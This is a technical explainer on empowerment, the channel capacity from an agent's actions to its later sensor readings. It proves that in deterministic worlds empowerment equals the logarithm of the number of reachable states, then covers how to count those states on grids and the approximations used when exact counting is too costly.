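# Empowerment in deterministic environments as the logarithm of reachable states

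## What empowerment measures

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's next actions could determine what the agent senses afterwards. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Since 2005, researchers in artificial life, robotics and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) have used it as a general measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach with those actions.

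An agent on a square grid with no edges can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put at each step, and its sensor reports which cell it is in. It could be in any of five cells after one move, 13 after two, and 61 after five. Its empowerment over five moves is the logarithm of the number of cells it could reach, which is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. Nearby walls would put some of the 61 cells out of reach and lower the agent's empowerment.

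*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed scoring a state by the capacity of a communication channel. The channel's input is the agent's actions, and its output is the later sensor reading. This definition of empowerment does not mention counting states.

### The 2005 proposal

Klyubin and colleagues wanted an alternative to utility functions that designers write by hand and adjust for each new task. A similar problem arises in evolution, because death gives an animal very little guidance about which of its many possible moves are good. The researchers hypothesised that organisms might do better with a utility function that is local, requiring no long history or knowledge of the whole world, and universal, taking the same form for every species.

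*Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, a companion paper of the same year, lists quantities that give an agent more options as they increase: the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's status in its group, the money in a person's bank account. Board games supplied a precedent for measuring options directly. Othello players call the number of moves open to a player "mobility", and the discovery of that idea was a breakthrough in the game's strategy. Other things being equal, the player with more moves is better off on average, so keeping more moves open is good advice for an agent that has no better guide to what it should do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – An Introduction*, give an everyday example: most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open.

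The companion paper gives two reasons not to simply count the available actions, as in Othello. Different actions may lead to the same result, and the same action may lead to different results on different occasions. A result must also be something the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but a patient who never perceives any effect of this will never know of that control. Klyubin and colleagues therefore defined results by the agent's own sensor, so only differences that reach the sensor add to the score.

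### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The definition rests on three standard quantities. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a random outcome X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits (Belikov, 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*). An entropy of log₂ k, which k equally likely outcomes have, is the maximum for k outcomes. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because guessing "heads" is usually right.

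Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about Y that remains on average for someone who already knows X.

A channel, in this mathematics, is just a table of probabilities p(y | x): for each input x, how likely each output y is. The table is a given. How often to use each input is up to the sender, and the mutual information depends on that choice. Channel capacity is the mutual information under the best possible choice:

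C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

*Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) uses a channel with two inputs and two outputs as an illustration. The inputs could be two buttons and the outputs two lamps. If each button always lights its own lamp, knowing which button was pressed leaves no uncertainty about the lamp, so H(Y | X) = 0 and the mutual information equals H(Y). Pressing one button nine times in ten transmits 0.47 bits per press, while pressing the two equally often transmits one bit. Two outcomes can never carry more than one bit, so that is the channel's capacity.

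Now suppose a fault lights the wrong lamp one time in four. If the buttons are pressed equally often, the uncertainty about the lamp is still one bit. But knowing which button was pressed now leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the capacity drops to about 0.19 bits. Both lamps can still light, but the sender has lost most of the ability to decide which one does.

### n-step empowerment

To get empowerment, Klyubin and colleagues let the agent's body and its environment play the part of the channel. The input is a whole sequence of n actions, A = (A₁, …, Aₙ), and the output is the sensor reading Sₙ after the last of them. For an agent that starts in state s, n-step empowerment is

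Eₙ(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; Sₙ | s)

The number n is the horizon, and Sₙ is the end state as the sensor reports it. The starting state s is fixed, and A and Sₙ are random variables. The maximum is over every probability distribution over the possible action sequences. The 2005 formula left the starting state implicit. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) calculated empowerment separately for each starting state, and noted that both its value and the action probabilities that maximize it generally vary between states.

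This is the open-loop version, in which the agent fixes all n actions in advance and carries them out without checking its sensor. Salge and colleagues point out that this greatly simplifies the problem, because each sequence then behaves like a single action with no inner structure. An agent with five actions and a horizon of five has 5⁵ = 3,125 such sequences. Closed-loop versions, in which the agent can respond to what it senses along the way, need more complex methods.

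Two examples from the 2005 paper show that empowerment depends on the outcomes an agent can reliably produce and distinguish, rather than on its number of actions. In the first, an agent has a hundred different actions, but all of them lead to the same sensor reading. The end state has zero entropy, so empowerment is zero. In the second, an agent can reliably force the world into either of two states that it can tell apart. Its empowerment is one bit, whether it has two actions or a hundred.

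Empowerment measures only what an agent can reliably bring about. Capdepuy describes an environment in which the sensor shows one of two readings at random, whatever the agent does. Both readings occur, so the end state has one bit of entropy. But the conditional entropy is also one bit, because knowing the action doesn't help predict the reading, and the difference between the two entropies is zero. An agent can therefore lack empowerment either because its world never changes or because its actions don't affect how the world changes.

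### The score, the maximising probabilities and the agent's behaviour

Computing empowerment requires finding the action probabilities that maximise the formula. The agent does not have to act on those probabilities, even if it is described as "maximising empowerment".

An agent in a long corridor must step one cell left or right at each move, and its horizon is two moves. Left-left takes it two cells left, right-right takes it two cells right, and the two mixed sequences return it to its starting cell, so four sequences lead to three end states. If the agent chooses each sequence a quarter of the time, it ends at its starting cell half the time, and the mutual information between sequence and end state is 1.5 bits. If it instead gives left-left and right-right a third of the probability each and splits the last third between the mixed sequences, the three end states become equally likely,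 and the mutual information rises to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. No other distribution gives a higher value, so the starting cell's empowerment is about 1.58 bits.

More than one set of probabilities attains the score, because the last third can be divided in any way between left-right and right-left. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in discrete worlds without chance, the maximising probabilities lead an agent to visit its end states uniformly, which selecting actions uniformly usually does not. They suggest using those probabilities as an efficient exploration policy. That is sensible, but the cell's score does not depend on whether anyone acts this way. The difference between scoring a state and predicting behaviour matters when Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation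 as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, apply empowerment to a human whom a robot is supposed to help. They use the maximising behaviour to score the state, and explicitly not as a model of what the human will do.

An agent that seeks empowerment compares the empowerment of the states it can reach and moves towards those with higher values. In a corridor closed at both ends, where the agent can step left, step right or stand still, two moves can lead to three different cells from a cell against an end wall, and to five from any cell at least two steps from both ends. An agent that starts at the wall will walk two cells inward, where its empowerment stops rising. If Capdepuy's general account of such agents holds here, it will then stop. If a disturbance pushes it back towards the wall, it will return. An agent that instead chose its actions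 at random, using the probabilities that maximise channel capacity, would keep moving left and right.

Published work does not always use the phrase "empowerment maximisation" carefully. Belikov notes that empowerment is a property of a state, the dynamics of the world and the set of actions, so no policy (a rule for choosing actions) can change the empowerment of a given state. Belikov uses the phrase both for training a policy to bring its actual information flow close to the capacity and for training it to visit states where the capacity is high. A reader who meets the phrase elsewhere has to find out which of these the researchers did.

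### Potential and effective empowerment

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish *potential empowerment*, the maximum mutual information, from *effective empowerment*, the mutual information that a particular policy produces. The first measures what an agent could do from a state, and the second measures what it does. In their example, a hiker who climbs to a mountain peak and stays there, with every trail open, is seeking potential empowerment, while one who picks among the trails and walks down is exercising effective empowerment. They credit the distinction to Capdepuy's thesis, which contrasts potential and actual information flow. Belikov's "on-policy empowerment" is effective empowerment for a single action.

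In the left-or-right corridor, the cell's potential empowerment is 1.58 bits whatever policy the agent follows. An agent that flips a fair coin for each step has an effective empowerment of 1.5 bits. An agent that always walks left has an effective empowerment of zero, because its action sequence is certain in advance and the end state adds no information about it. Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, which is the maximum over candidate policies, including the one in use. But it can be zero even when potential empowerment is high, so high potential empowerment is not evidence of realised influence.

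The distinction also matters when interpreting results about trained agents. According to Ji and colleagues, many methods now estimate and maximise effective empowerment in large continuous problems, but they know of none that does the same for potential empowerment at scale. A value reported from such a system therefore probably describes a policy, and at best gives a lower bound on the state's score. Their definitions also differ from the 2005 formula in two ways, so their general figures need not match an n-step score. They replace fixed action sequences with "skills", which are policies that react to what the agent senses, and they read the end state at a random stopping time instead of after exactly n steps. Without a qualifier, "empowerment" normally means the potential kind, as it did in 2005.

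### The result for worlds without chance

Finding the maximum in the definition generally takes an iterative algorithm. In a deterministic world, one in which a starting state and an action sequence fix a single end state, it does not. Write Rₙ(s) for the reachable set, the set of all end states that some sequence of n actions produces from s, and |Rₙ(s)| for its size. Then

Eₙ(s) = log₂ |Rₙ(s)|

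Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment in their grid as the logarithm of the number of reachable states in 2005. Salge and colleagues derived this formula for deterministic worlds in general, and Ji and colleagues restate it as a lemma. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes the formula as reducing empowerment to a measure of mobility or reachability. This is close to the Othello player's rule of thumb, except that empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes rather than moves.

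The formula makes empowerment much easier to compute. For the agent on the open grid, looking five moves ahead, the definition requires maximizing over all probability distributions on 3,125 action sequences, while the formula requires only counting the 61 cells the agent can reach. The number of sequences that lead to each cell doesn't matter, and the calculation doesn't involve probabilities.

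## Why the capacity of a noiseless world is a count

The formula Eₙ(s) = log₂ |Rₙ(s)| follows from the definition of channel capacity in two steps. It holds under four conditions: the agent can reach only finitely many end states, the starting state is known, the starting state and the actions fully determine the outcome, and the outcome is a sensor reading at one fixed time.

### The four conditions

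An agent with a finite number |A| of actions has |A|ⁿ action sequences of length n. Each sequence leads to one end state, so the agent can reach at most |A|ⁿ end states. An agent that can turn to any angle might be able to reach infinitely many distinguishable end states. It could then pick any k of them and go to each equally often, which would transmit log₂ k bits. Since k has no upper limit, the capacity would be infinite.

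The count gives the capacity only if the starting state is known. For example, a lamp may have one button that turns it on and another that turns it off, with hidden wiring that is equally likely to assign them either way. If the agent knows the wiring, its empowerment over one press is one bit. If it doesn't, each button leaves the lamp on with probability one half, so the capacity is zero. Salge and colleagues point out that empowerment can vanish when it is calculated over all starting states together, even if its average over separate starting states is well above zero. The starting state therefore has to include every fact that affects the outcome, such as the wiring here.

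The sensor and any other agents must be deterministic, as well as the physics. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure the empowerment of a human who shares a world with a robot, averaging over the robot's possible actions to get the human's channel. A robot that chose its actions at random would add noise to that channel, even in a world with deterministic rules. In their deterministic example, the robot does the same thing every time.

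Randomness can also come from when the sensor is read. Suppose an agent in a corridor commits to stepping right twice, and a coin flip decides whether the sensor is read after one step or two. The agent could be in either of two cells at that moment, so one bit of uncertainty remains even though its movements are predictable. Ji and colleagues use a random stopping time in their main definition but return to a fixed horizon to prove the counting formula.

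Klyubin and colleagues note in their companion paper that the whole sequence of readings could be used instead of only the final one. The capacity of a deterministic world would then still be the logarithm of a count, but of distinguishable paths. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate this in their deterministic examples. Their numbers can therefore be higher than the n-step score for the same world, because distinguishable paths to the same end state are counted separately.

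### The proof

Start with the mutual information between the action sequence A and the end state Sₙ:

I(A; Sₙ | s) = H(Sₙ | s) − H(Sₙ | A, s)

In a deterministic world, anyone who knows the start and the action sequence also knows the end state. The last term is therefore zero for every choice of action probabilities, which leaves

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a) of H(Sₙ | s)

The remaining problem is to make the end state as unpredictable as possible for someone who knows the start but not the actions.

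Let k be the number of end states in the reachable set, and let pᵢ be the probability that the agent finishes in the i-th of them. The entropy falls short of log₂ k by

log₂ k − H(Sₙ | s) = Σ pᵢ log₂ (k pᵢ)

This shortfall is never negative. For any positive x, ln x is at least 1 − 1/x, so each term with pᵢ > 0 is at least (pᵢ − 1/k)/ln 2. The pᵢ add up to 1 and there are at most k such terms, so their sum is at least zero. It equals zero only when every pᵢ is 1/k. So no choice of action probabilities can give more than log₂ k bits.

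The agent can make all k end states equally likely. Each end state is reachable by definition, so at least one action sequence leads to it. If the agent selects one such sequence for each end state and uses each with probability 1/k, it finishes in each end state with probability 1/k, and the entropy is exactly log₂ k. This construction depends on the absence of noise. On a noisy channel, the sender often cannot make the outputs equally likely, and doing so would not necessarily maximise the mutual information.

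In their version of this argument, Salge and colleagues define the reachable set as every state that some action produces with probability "at least 0". That would include all states, so they clearly mean "above 0". Their proof relies on action probabilities that make the reachable states equally likely. Ji and colleagues show how to construct these probabilities, using one action sequence for each end state.

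Klyubin and colleagues attributed the count in their 2005 maze to deterministic actions and the nature of the sensor. They also observed that an agent can treat all action sequences with the same effect on its sensor as a single "meta-action". A deterministic world has exactly one meta-action per end state, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of meta-actions.

### A corridor with duplicate routes

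Suppose, for example, that an agent in a long corridor can step left, step right or stay put. Over a horizon of two actions, its nine action sequences lead to five end states.

| End cell | Sequences | Number of sequences | Probability of the cell if all sequences are equally likely | Probability of each sequence in a distribution that attains the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two to the left | LL | 1 | 1/9 | 1/5 |
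| One to the left | LS, SL | 2 | 2/9 | 1/10 |
| Starting cell | LR, RL, SS | 3 | 3/9 | 1/15 |
| One to the right | RS, SR | 2 | 2/9 | 1/10 |
| Two to the right | RR | 1 | 1/9 | 1/5 |

If the agent picks each sequence with probability 1/9, the end state has an entropy of about 2.20 bits, which is about 0.12 bits below the maximum of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The difference comes entirely from duplicate routes. Three sequences lead back to the starting cell and only one leads to each of the outermost cells, so a randomly acting agent finishes near its start too often to reach the maximum.

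The gap widens with the horizon. Over ten steps the agent can reach 21 cells, which gives an empowerment of about 4.39 bits, but uniformly random sequences produce only about 3.41 bits, the entropy of fewer than 11 equally likely cells. Of the 59,049 sequences, 8,953 return the agent to its starting cell, while just one takes it ten cells to the left. Measuring the entropy of random behaviour therefore underestimates empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* notes that randomly sampled actions almost never have the maximising distribution, but they can still help to find the reachable states, whose number is all that is needed to calculate empowerment.

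*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) gives a smaller example of duplicate options. If one option always leads to one state and two others always lead to a second state, the agent effectively has two options.

The corridor also shows why the definition uses probabilities for whole sequences. An agent that chooses its two moves independently cannot make the five cells equally likely. To end two cells to the left with probability 1/5 and two cells to the right with probability 1/5, it would have to produce left-right and right-left with a combined probability of at least 2/5, but both sequences end at the starting cell, which should have a probability of only 1/5. The distribution in the table avoids this by making the second move depend on the first. After moving left, the agent moves left again with probability 6/11 and moves right with probability only 2/11.

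### Weighting sequences by their number of duplicates

The proof uses one sequence per end state and ignores the rest. Mohamed and Rezende derive a distribution that uses all of them. Let m(a) be the number of sequences, including a itself, that finish in the same end state as a. Give each sequence the weight 1/m(a). The sequences that lead to any one end state then have a total weight of one, so the weights of all sequences add up to the number of end states:

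Σ 1/m(a) = |Rₙ(s)|

Dividing each weight by this total gives probabilities that make every end state equally likely. In the corridor, the weights are 1 each for LL and RR, 1/2 each for the four sequences that finish one cell away, and 1/3 each for the three that return to the start. They add up to five, and dividing by five gives the last column of the table.

Mohamed and Rezende obtained these weights from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard iterative method for computing channel capacity. In a deterministic world, each update of the algorithm divides the probability of every sequence by the current probability of its end state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Write q(a) for the current probability of sequence a, and Q(a) for the total current probability of all sequences that share its end state. The update is then

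new q(a) = (1/Z) × q(a) / Q(a)

where Z is the rescaling constant. If all M sequences start with probability 1/M, then Q(a) is m(a)/M, and q(a)/Q(a) is 1/m(a). A single update therefore produces the path-counting weights, with Z equal to the number of end states. A second update changes nothing, because all end states now have the same probability. The logarithm of Z is the empowerment.

The first update makes the end states equally likely from any starting distribution, uniform or not, that gives each end state some probability. It preserves the proportions among sequences with the same end state, so different starting distributions can lead to different answers for q(a), all with the same capacity. But Salge and colleagues warn that the algorithm can never raise a probability from zero, so if every sequence leading to an end state starts at zero, that state is permanently excluded from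 the calculation.

The update needs the current probability q(a) in the numerator. If programmers replace it with 1, the first update from a uniform start still gives the right weights, but the second restores the uniform distribution, and the calculation alternates between the two forever.

The count is enough to compute the score. An agent meant to visit its end states equally often can either use the weights or pick an end state uniformly at random and follow any sequence that leads there.

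### Two upper limits

The counting formula immediately gives two upper limits on empowerment. Each sequence leads to only one end state, so there cannot be more end states than sequences. There also cannot be more end states than the number |S| of different readings the sensor can give. Therefore

Eₙ(s) ≤ n log₂ |A| and Eₙ(s) ≤ log₂ |S|

Both limits still hold when there is noise, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. The action limit also holds for Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version of empowerment, in which the agent can respond to what it senses and the outcome is the whole trajectory.

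An agent's empowerment reaches the action limit only if every action sequence ends in a different state. On a grid, this is usually true only for a single move. On the open grid, empowerment over one move equals the limit of log₂ 5 bits, but over five moves it is 5.93 bits, just over half the limit of about 11.61 bits.

An agent reaches the sensor limit when it can produce every possible reading. In a ten-by-ten maze whose sensor reports the agent's cell, this limit is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. With five actions, the sensor limit is already lower than the action limit at a horizon of three, although the agent can reach at most 25 cells in three moves, even on open ground. In the maze that Klyubin and colleagues studied, the best cell scored 6.41 bits at a horizon of ten, which corresponds to reaching 85 of the 100 cells.

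An experiment in their companion paper shows how a sensor can limit empowerment. The agent's sensor had 16 possible readings, which gave a rough direction to a signal source, and the researchers used an evolutionary search to find sets of moves that maximised empowerment over four steps. At the three starting places closest to the source, the best sets reached 4 bits, the most that 16 readings allow. Four different moves, which gave the agent 256 sequences (8 bits), were enough to reach this limit, so adding more moves could not have raised the score. At the three more distant places, the best score was 2.807 bits, or log₂ 7, because four steps of limited length could not change the direction to the source enough to produce all 16 readings. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, the agent reached 4 bits in all six places.

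### Why feedback does not help

The definition assumes open-loop control. Closed-loop control, which lets the agent respond to its sensor along the way, can in general give it more influence, but it adds no reachable end states when the world is deterministic and the starting state is known.

Under any rule for choosing actions in response to readings, the start state determines the first action, and the two together determine the next reading. The rule then determines the second action, and so on to the end. The agent could therefore work out the whole sequence before moving, so an open-loop agent could use the same one. If the rule involves coin flips, each possible series of flips gives one fixed sequence. Every closed-loop rule therefore leads to end states already in the reachable set, so the entropy of those states is at most log₂ |Rₙ(s)|. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise find that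 the open-loop and closed-loop values are equal in their deterministic example, even though they count trajectories rather than end states.

A related theorem from *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) helps explain this. When a controller tries to reduce the entropy of a system's state, the advantage of closed-loop control over the best open-loop control is at most the amount of information the controller gathers about the system. The theorem is about entropy reduction rather than channel capacity, so it doesn't prove the result for empowerment. But the reasoning is similar, because an agent that can predict every reading gathers no information by looking.

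The lamp with hidden wiring shows what changes when the starting state is unknown. Suppose the agent can press a button twice, and only the lamp's final state counts. If it has to choose both presses in advance, it has no control over the result. If it can look at the lamp after the first press, it learns one bit of information about the wiring, which gives it one bit of control because it can use the second press to turn the lamp on or off. Noise creates a similar need for feedback, and Gregor and colleagues argue that open-loop calculations, which assume the agent chooses its actions in advance, tend to underestimate empowerment significantly in noisy worlds.

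### Every option is available with certainty

Channel capacity normally describes many uses of a channel. If a faulty lamp has a capacity of 0.19 bits, the sender can spread a message over a very large number of presses at an average rate close to 0.19 bits per press, with a very small chance of error, but cannot reliably transmit 0.19 bits with a single press. This interpretation is awkward for an agent that has to act once from its present state and may never return to it.

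In a deterministic world, this difficulty disappears. The agent in the corridor can pick any of its five end cells and be certain of finishing there on the first attempt. An observer who sees where it finishes can tell without error which one it picked. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the capacity in such cases a zero-error count.

This certainty also explains why two definitions of the reachable set agree. Salge and colleagues' definition, with the misprint corrected, includes every end state that some action sequence produces with probability above zero. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) instead uses the set of states that the agent can reach with probability one in exactly t steps, and defines deterministic empowerment as the logarithm of its size. Without chance, a given action sequence produces a given end state with probability zero or one, so any state the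 agent can reach with probability above zero it can also reach with probability one, whereas under noise the two sets can differ.

The certainty depends on knowing which sequence leads where. The formula counts every end state that some sequence produces, even if the agent has not discovered that sequence. An agent that knows only two of the nine sequences in the corridor can choose between at most two end cells, although its starting cell scores log₂ 5. Gregor and colleagues object that a possible action is no use to an agent that cannot learn how to do it, so their method estimates control from options the agent has learned to use.

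## How to count reachable states on a grid

A program can count reachable states without listing any action sequences. It keeps a set of states and replaces that set n times:

```
R = {current state}
repeat n times:
    R = every state that one action produces from some state in R
readings = the sensor readings of the states in R, without duplicates
empowerment = log2(number of readings)
```

After k rounds, R contains exactly the states the agent could be in after k actions. Any state the agent can reach in k + 1 actions is one action away from a state it can reach in k, so the next round includes it. R is a set, so it stores each state only once, even if several routes lead there. Merging these routes loses no reachable states, because what can happen next depends on the current state of the world, not on how the agent got there.

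R has to contain complete world states until the last two lines. In a block-building game, for example, two routes may lead to the same cell while only one leaves the agent with a block in its inventory. If the program merged these states because their positions match, it would lose everything the agent could build with the block. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) likewise simulates the complete world and uses the agent's sensor only to tell the end states apart.

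Merging duplicate states avoids almost all of the computation. With five actions and a horizon of ten, there are 9,765,625 action sequences, but they lead to only 221 cells on an open grid. The program above computes the result of a single action 3,350 times, while a program that follows every sequence does so 12,207,030 times, even if it shares the work for sequences that begin the same way.

Published accounts tend to overstate how much computation an exact count requires. Salge and colleagues say that every action sequence must be checked, and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* says the same. This is necessary only if the program cannot recognise when two sequences lead to the same world state. If it can, it can merge those sequences, but merging helps much less when actions have lasting effects on the world. An agent that digs and builds can produce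 a huge number of block arrangements, even if its sensor reports only its position, so an exact count may be infeasible.

### The open-grid formula

After n actions on an open grid, an agent that can step to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put could be in any cell that is at most n moves away. There is one cell at distance zero (the starting cell), and there are 4k cells at each distance k from 1 to n. The total is

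1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1

The logarithm of this number is the formula Klyubin and colleagues gave in 2005. The table's last two columns show how the results change if the agent must move at every step.

| Horizon n | Sequences of five actions | End cells with a stay action | Empowerment (bits) | End cells without a stay action | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 | 4 | 2.00 |
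| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 | 36 | 5.17 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 7.79 | 121 | 6.92 |

The number of reachable states grows roughly with the square of the horizon, so doubling a long horizon adds about two bits. In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues note that empowerment on such grids grows only logarithmically with the horizon.

### "In exactly n steps" and "within n steps"

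Empowerment depends on the sensor reading after exactly n actions. If the agent can stay put, it can reach a nearby cell early and wait there, so it can reach the same cells in exactly n steps as within n steps. Salge and colleagues therefore describe empowerment in a maze with a do-nothing action as the logarithm of the number of states at a distance of n or less.

This works only if waiting leaves the whole world unchanged. In the block world that Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues used, lava spreads every four time steps and kills an agent next to it. An agent in that world may be able to reach a cell in two steps but not survive there until the tenth.

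If the grid is coloured like a chessboard and the agent has no stay action, every move takes it to the other colour. The agent is therefore on its starting colour after an even number of moves and on the other colour after an odd number.

We can count the remaining cells by giving each position two diagonal coordinates, x + y and x − y. Each of the four moves changes both coordinates by one, in a different combination of up and down. After n moves each coordinate can have any of n + 1 values, independently of the other, so there are (n + 1)² end cells. The n² cells of the other colour within range are the ones the agent could have reached in n − 1 moves. MathWorld's *Centered Square Number* gives the total for both colours as n² + (n + 1)², which equals 2n² + 2n + 1.

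Walls break the parity rule. In most grid worlds, an agent that tries to walk into a wall stays where it is, so the attempt has the same effect as a stay action. An agent that bumps into a wall once can finish on the colour that would otherwise be out of reach.

Including a stay action can change which cells look desirable. Suppose an agent stands next to a long straight wall and has a horizon of two. With a stay action it can reach nine cells, compared with 13 in the open, so it has a reason to move away from the wall. Without a stay action it can reach nine cells in both places. The wall puts some cells out of reach, but for each of them, bumping into the wall lets the agent reach the mirror-image cell on its own side, which has the other checkerboard colour. The same holds at every horizon and every distance from the wall, so without a stay action a single straight wall doesn't affect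 the score. A corner does lower it, since an agent there can reach only six cells at a horizon of two.

Some programs count every state the agent can pass through, not just those it can occupy at the end. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues call this "aggregated empowerment" and note that it is a somewhat different quantity. On an open grid without a stay action, counting this way raises the total at a horizon of ten from 121 to 221. The larger number is correct only if the agent may stop early.

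### Sampling action sequences

When the set of world states is too large to store, a program can try random action sequences and count the different outcomes. The agent can reach every outcome the program finds, so the result is a lower bound on the true count.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* uses this method, called sparse sampling, in a three-dimensional world inspired by Minecraft. The agent has twelve actions, including moving, taking and placing blocks, and waiting. Its horizon is 15 steps, which gives about 15 quadrillion possible sequences. Before each move, for each action, the agent simulates 1,000 random sequences from the resulting state and counts the different positions in which they end. It then takes the action with the highest count.

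The researchers gave this controller to agents with three different bodies, in a world of 3 × 3 × 8 cells. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug up blocks and built staircases from them. A flying agent removed blocks in its way. An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was, since it could not have climbed out of a hole. In another experiment, lava gradually flooded the world, and the agents built islands, caves or dams, and none died in about 50 runs.

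These results show that the estimates are good enough to distinguish safety from disaster, but they are weaker evidence that the estimates can detect small differences. Early in the lava experiment, the estimates for the different actions were all between about 55 and 65 positions, and the researchers note that chance could easily change their order.

Random sampling tends to miss cells at the edge of the reachable set, because few action sequences end there. On the open grid with five actions and a horizon of five, 195 of the 3,125 sequences end in the cell immediately north of the start, but only one, five moves north, ends in the farthest cell in that direction. A sample of 1,000 sequences has a 73% chance of missing that cell. The chance is the same for each of the farthest cells to the south, east and west.

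If p(s) is the probability that a random sequence ends in state s, the expected number of different states in m independent samples is

Σ (1 − (1 − p(s))ᵐ)

For the grid above, this gives about 55 of the 61 cells with 1,000 samples, so the estimated empowerment would be roughly 5.8 bits. With 100 samples, it gives about 33 cells, or roughly 5.0 bits. The true value is 5.93 bits.

The 2014 paper presents this formula as an approximation, on the grounds that one sample cannot discover several states at once. In fact it is exact, because expected values add up even when events depend on each other. With a single sample the formula gives exactly one state, as it should. The approximation comes in when the researchers take the logarithm, because the logarithm of an average is generally higher than the average of the logarithms. (Their logarithmic version also has a misprint: the exponent should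 be the number of samples m, not n.)

The researchers tested the method on several distributions over ten outcomes. When all ten were equally likely, well under 50 samples gave a good estimate. When one outcome had a 91% probability and the others 1% each, the method needed many more. By the formula, 100 samples would find fewer than seven of the ten outcomes on average. Two states with the same true empowerment can therefore get quite different estimates.

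The 2014 paper argues that this bias can be useful. Outcomes that are easy to find usually have several routes leading to them, so an agent that prefers them is less vulnerable if one route becomes blocked. Random errors can also push an agent out of a place where every single move looks worse than staying. Both arguments are plausible, but they are arguments for a different score from empowerment, which counts each reachable outcome once, however many routes lead to it.

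The bias is harmful when a valuable region lies behind a narrow passage. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues placed an agent on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger area. To cross, the agent had to begin with a specific sequence of four actions. It had twelve actions to choose from, so a random sequence had a 1 in 20,736 chance of starting that way. With random sampling, a horizon of ten and at most 10,000 simulated actions per decision, the agent moved towards the bridge in only 2 of 100 runs.

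The researchers improved on this with a tree search, which spends more of its samples on opening moves that have already led to new states. The search worked better still when it gave extra weight to states that no alternative move had reached, counted states along the way, and tried every possible last action instead of a random one. With all three changes, the agent moved towards the bridge in 52% of runs, up from 2%, but it still missed a large and obvious gain about half the time.

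### Keeping a few sequences and extending them

Another approximation, called "impoverished empowerment", searches thoroughly over a short horizon, keeps a few of the action sequences it finds, and continues searching from the states where they end. Tom Anthony, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in a paper that Anthony reprints and criticises in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (2017).

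The agent can move in four directions on a grid with some walls, and it has no stay action. To plan 15 steps ahead, it first examines all 1,024 sequences of five moves and keeps 16. It extends each of these by every possible sequence of five moves, keeps 16 of the results, and then repeats this step once more. In total it examines 33,792 sequences instead of all 1,073,741,824.

The program groups sequences with similar outcomes, using the information bottleneck method. From each group it keeps the sequence that contributes most to the mutual information between actions and end states. Without noise, every end state contributes roughly the same amount, and the sequences that lead to it share that contribution. A sequence that is the only way to reach its end state therefore contributes most.

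Random sampling tends to miss end states with only one route, while impoverished empowerment favors them. In one test, the program kept four of the 4,096 sequences of six moves, and each was the only route to its end state. Such states tend to be at the extremes of the reachable set, so the method drops states near the middle.

Another weakness Anthony identifies is that two end states can each have a unique route and still be next to each other, so the agent can do almost all the same things from both. Sequences that start in different directions can also meet again later. Keeping both then wastes one of the few available places.

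A little noise reduces this problem. In a world of connected rooms, the researchers gave each action a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one. If two sequences lead to neighbouring cells, a random action in one can easily produce the end state of the other, so the end state is a less reliable sign of which sequence the agent chose. Such mix-ups are rare when the sequences lead to different rooms. The program therefore selected sequences that ended farther apart, and when it could keep only four, it selected one for each of the four rooms. Without noise, spreading the sequences out had no advantage, because one unique end cell was as good as another.

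With noise, the agent also sometimes pushed against the wall while passing through a doorway. Noise replaces 5% of actions with a random one, which matches the intended action a quarter of the time, so an action goes wrong with a probability of 3.75% (the thesis gives 3.25%, apparently by mistake). In a doorway, pushing against either side has the same effect, so the probability of an unwanted move drops to 2.5% when the agent pushes against the wall.

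Noise also makes the program use some of its effort to avoid accidents that would not happen in a deterministic world. Anthony therefore looked for a way to spread out the sequences without adding noise.

Counting cells on a simple grid doesn't require impoverished empowerment, which is a method for choosing useful action sequences and, as the 2011 paper states explicitly, gives up calculating a score for each state. On open ground with four moves and a horizon of 15, the set-based program finds all 256 end cells after computing fewer than 5,000 single moves.

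### Checking an implementation

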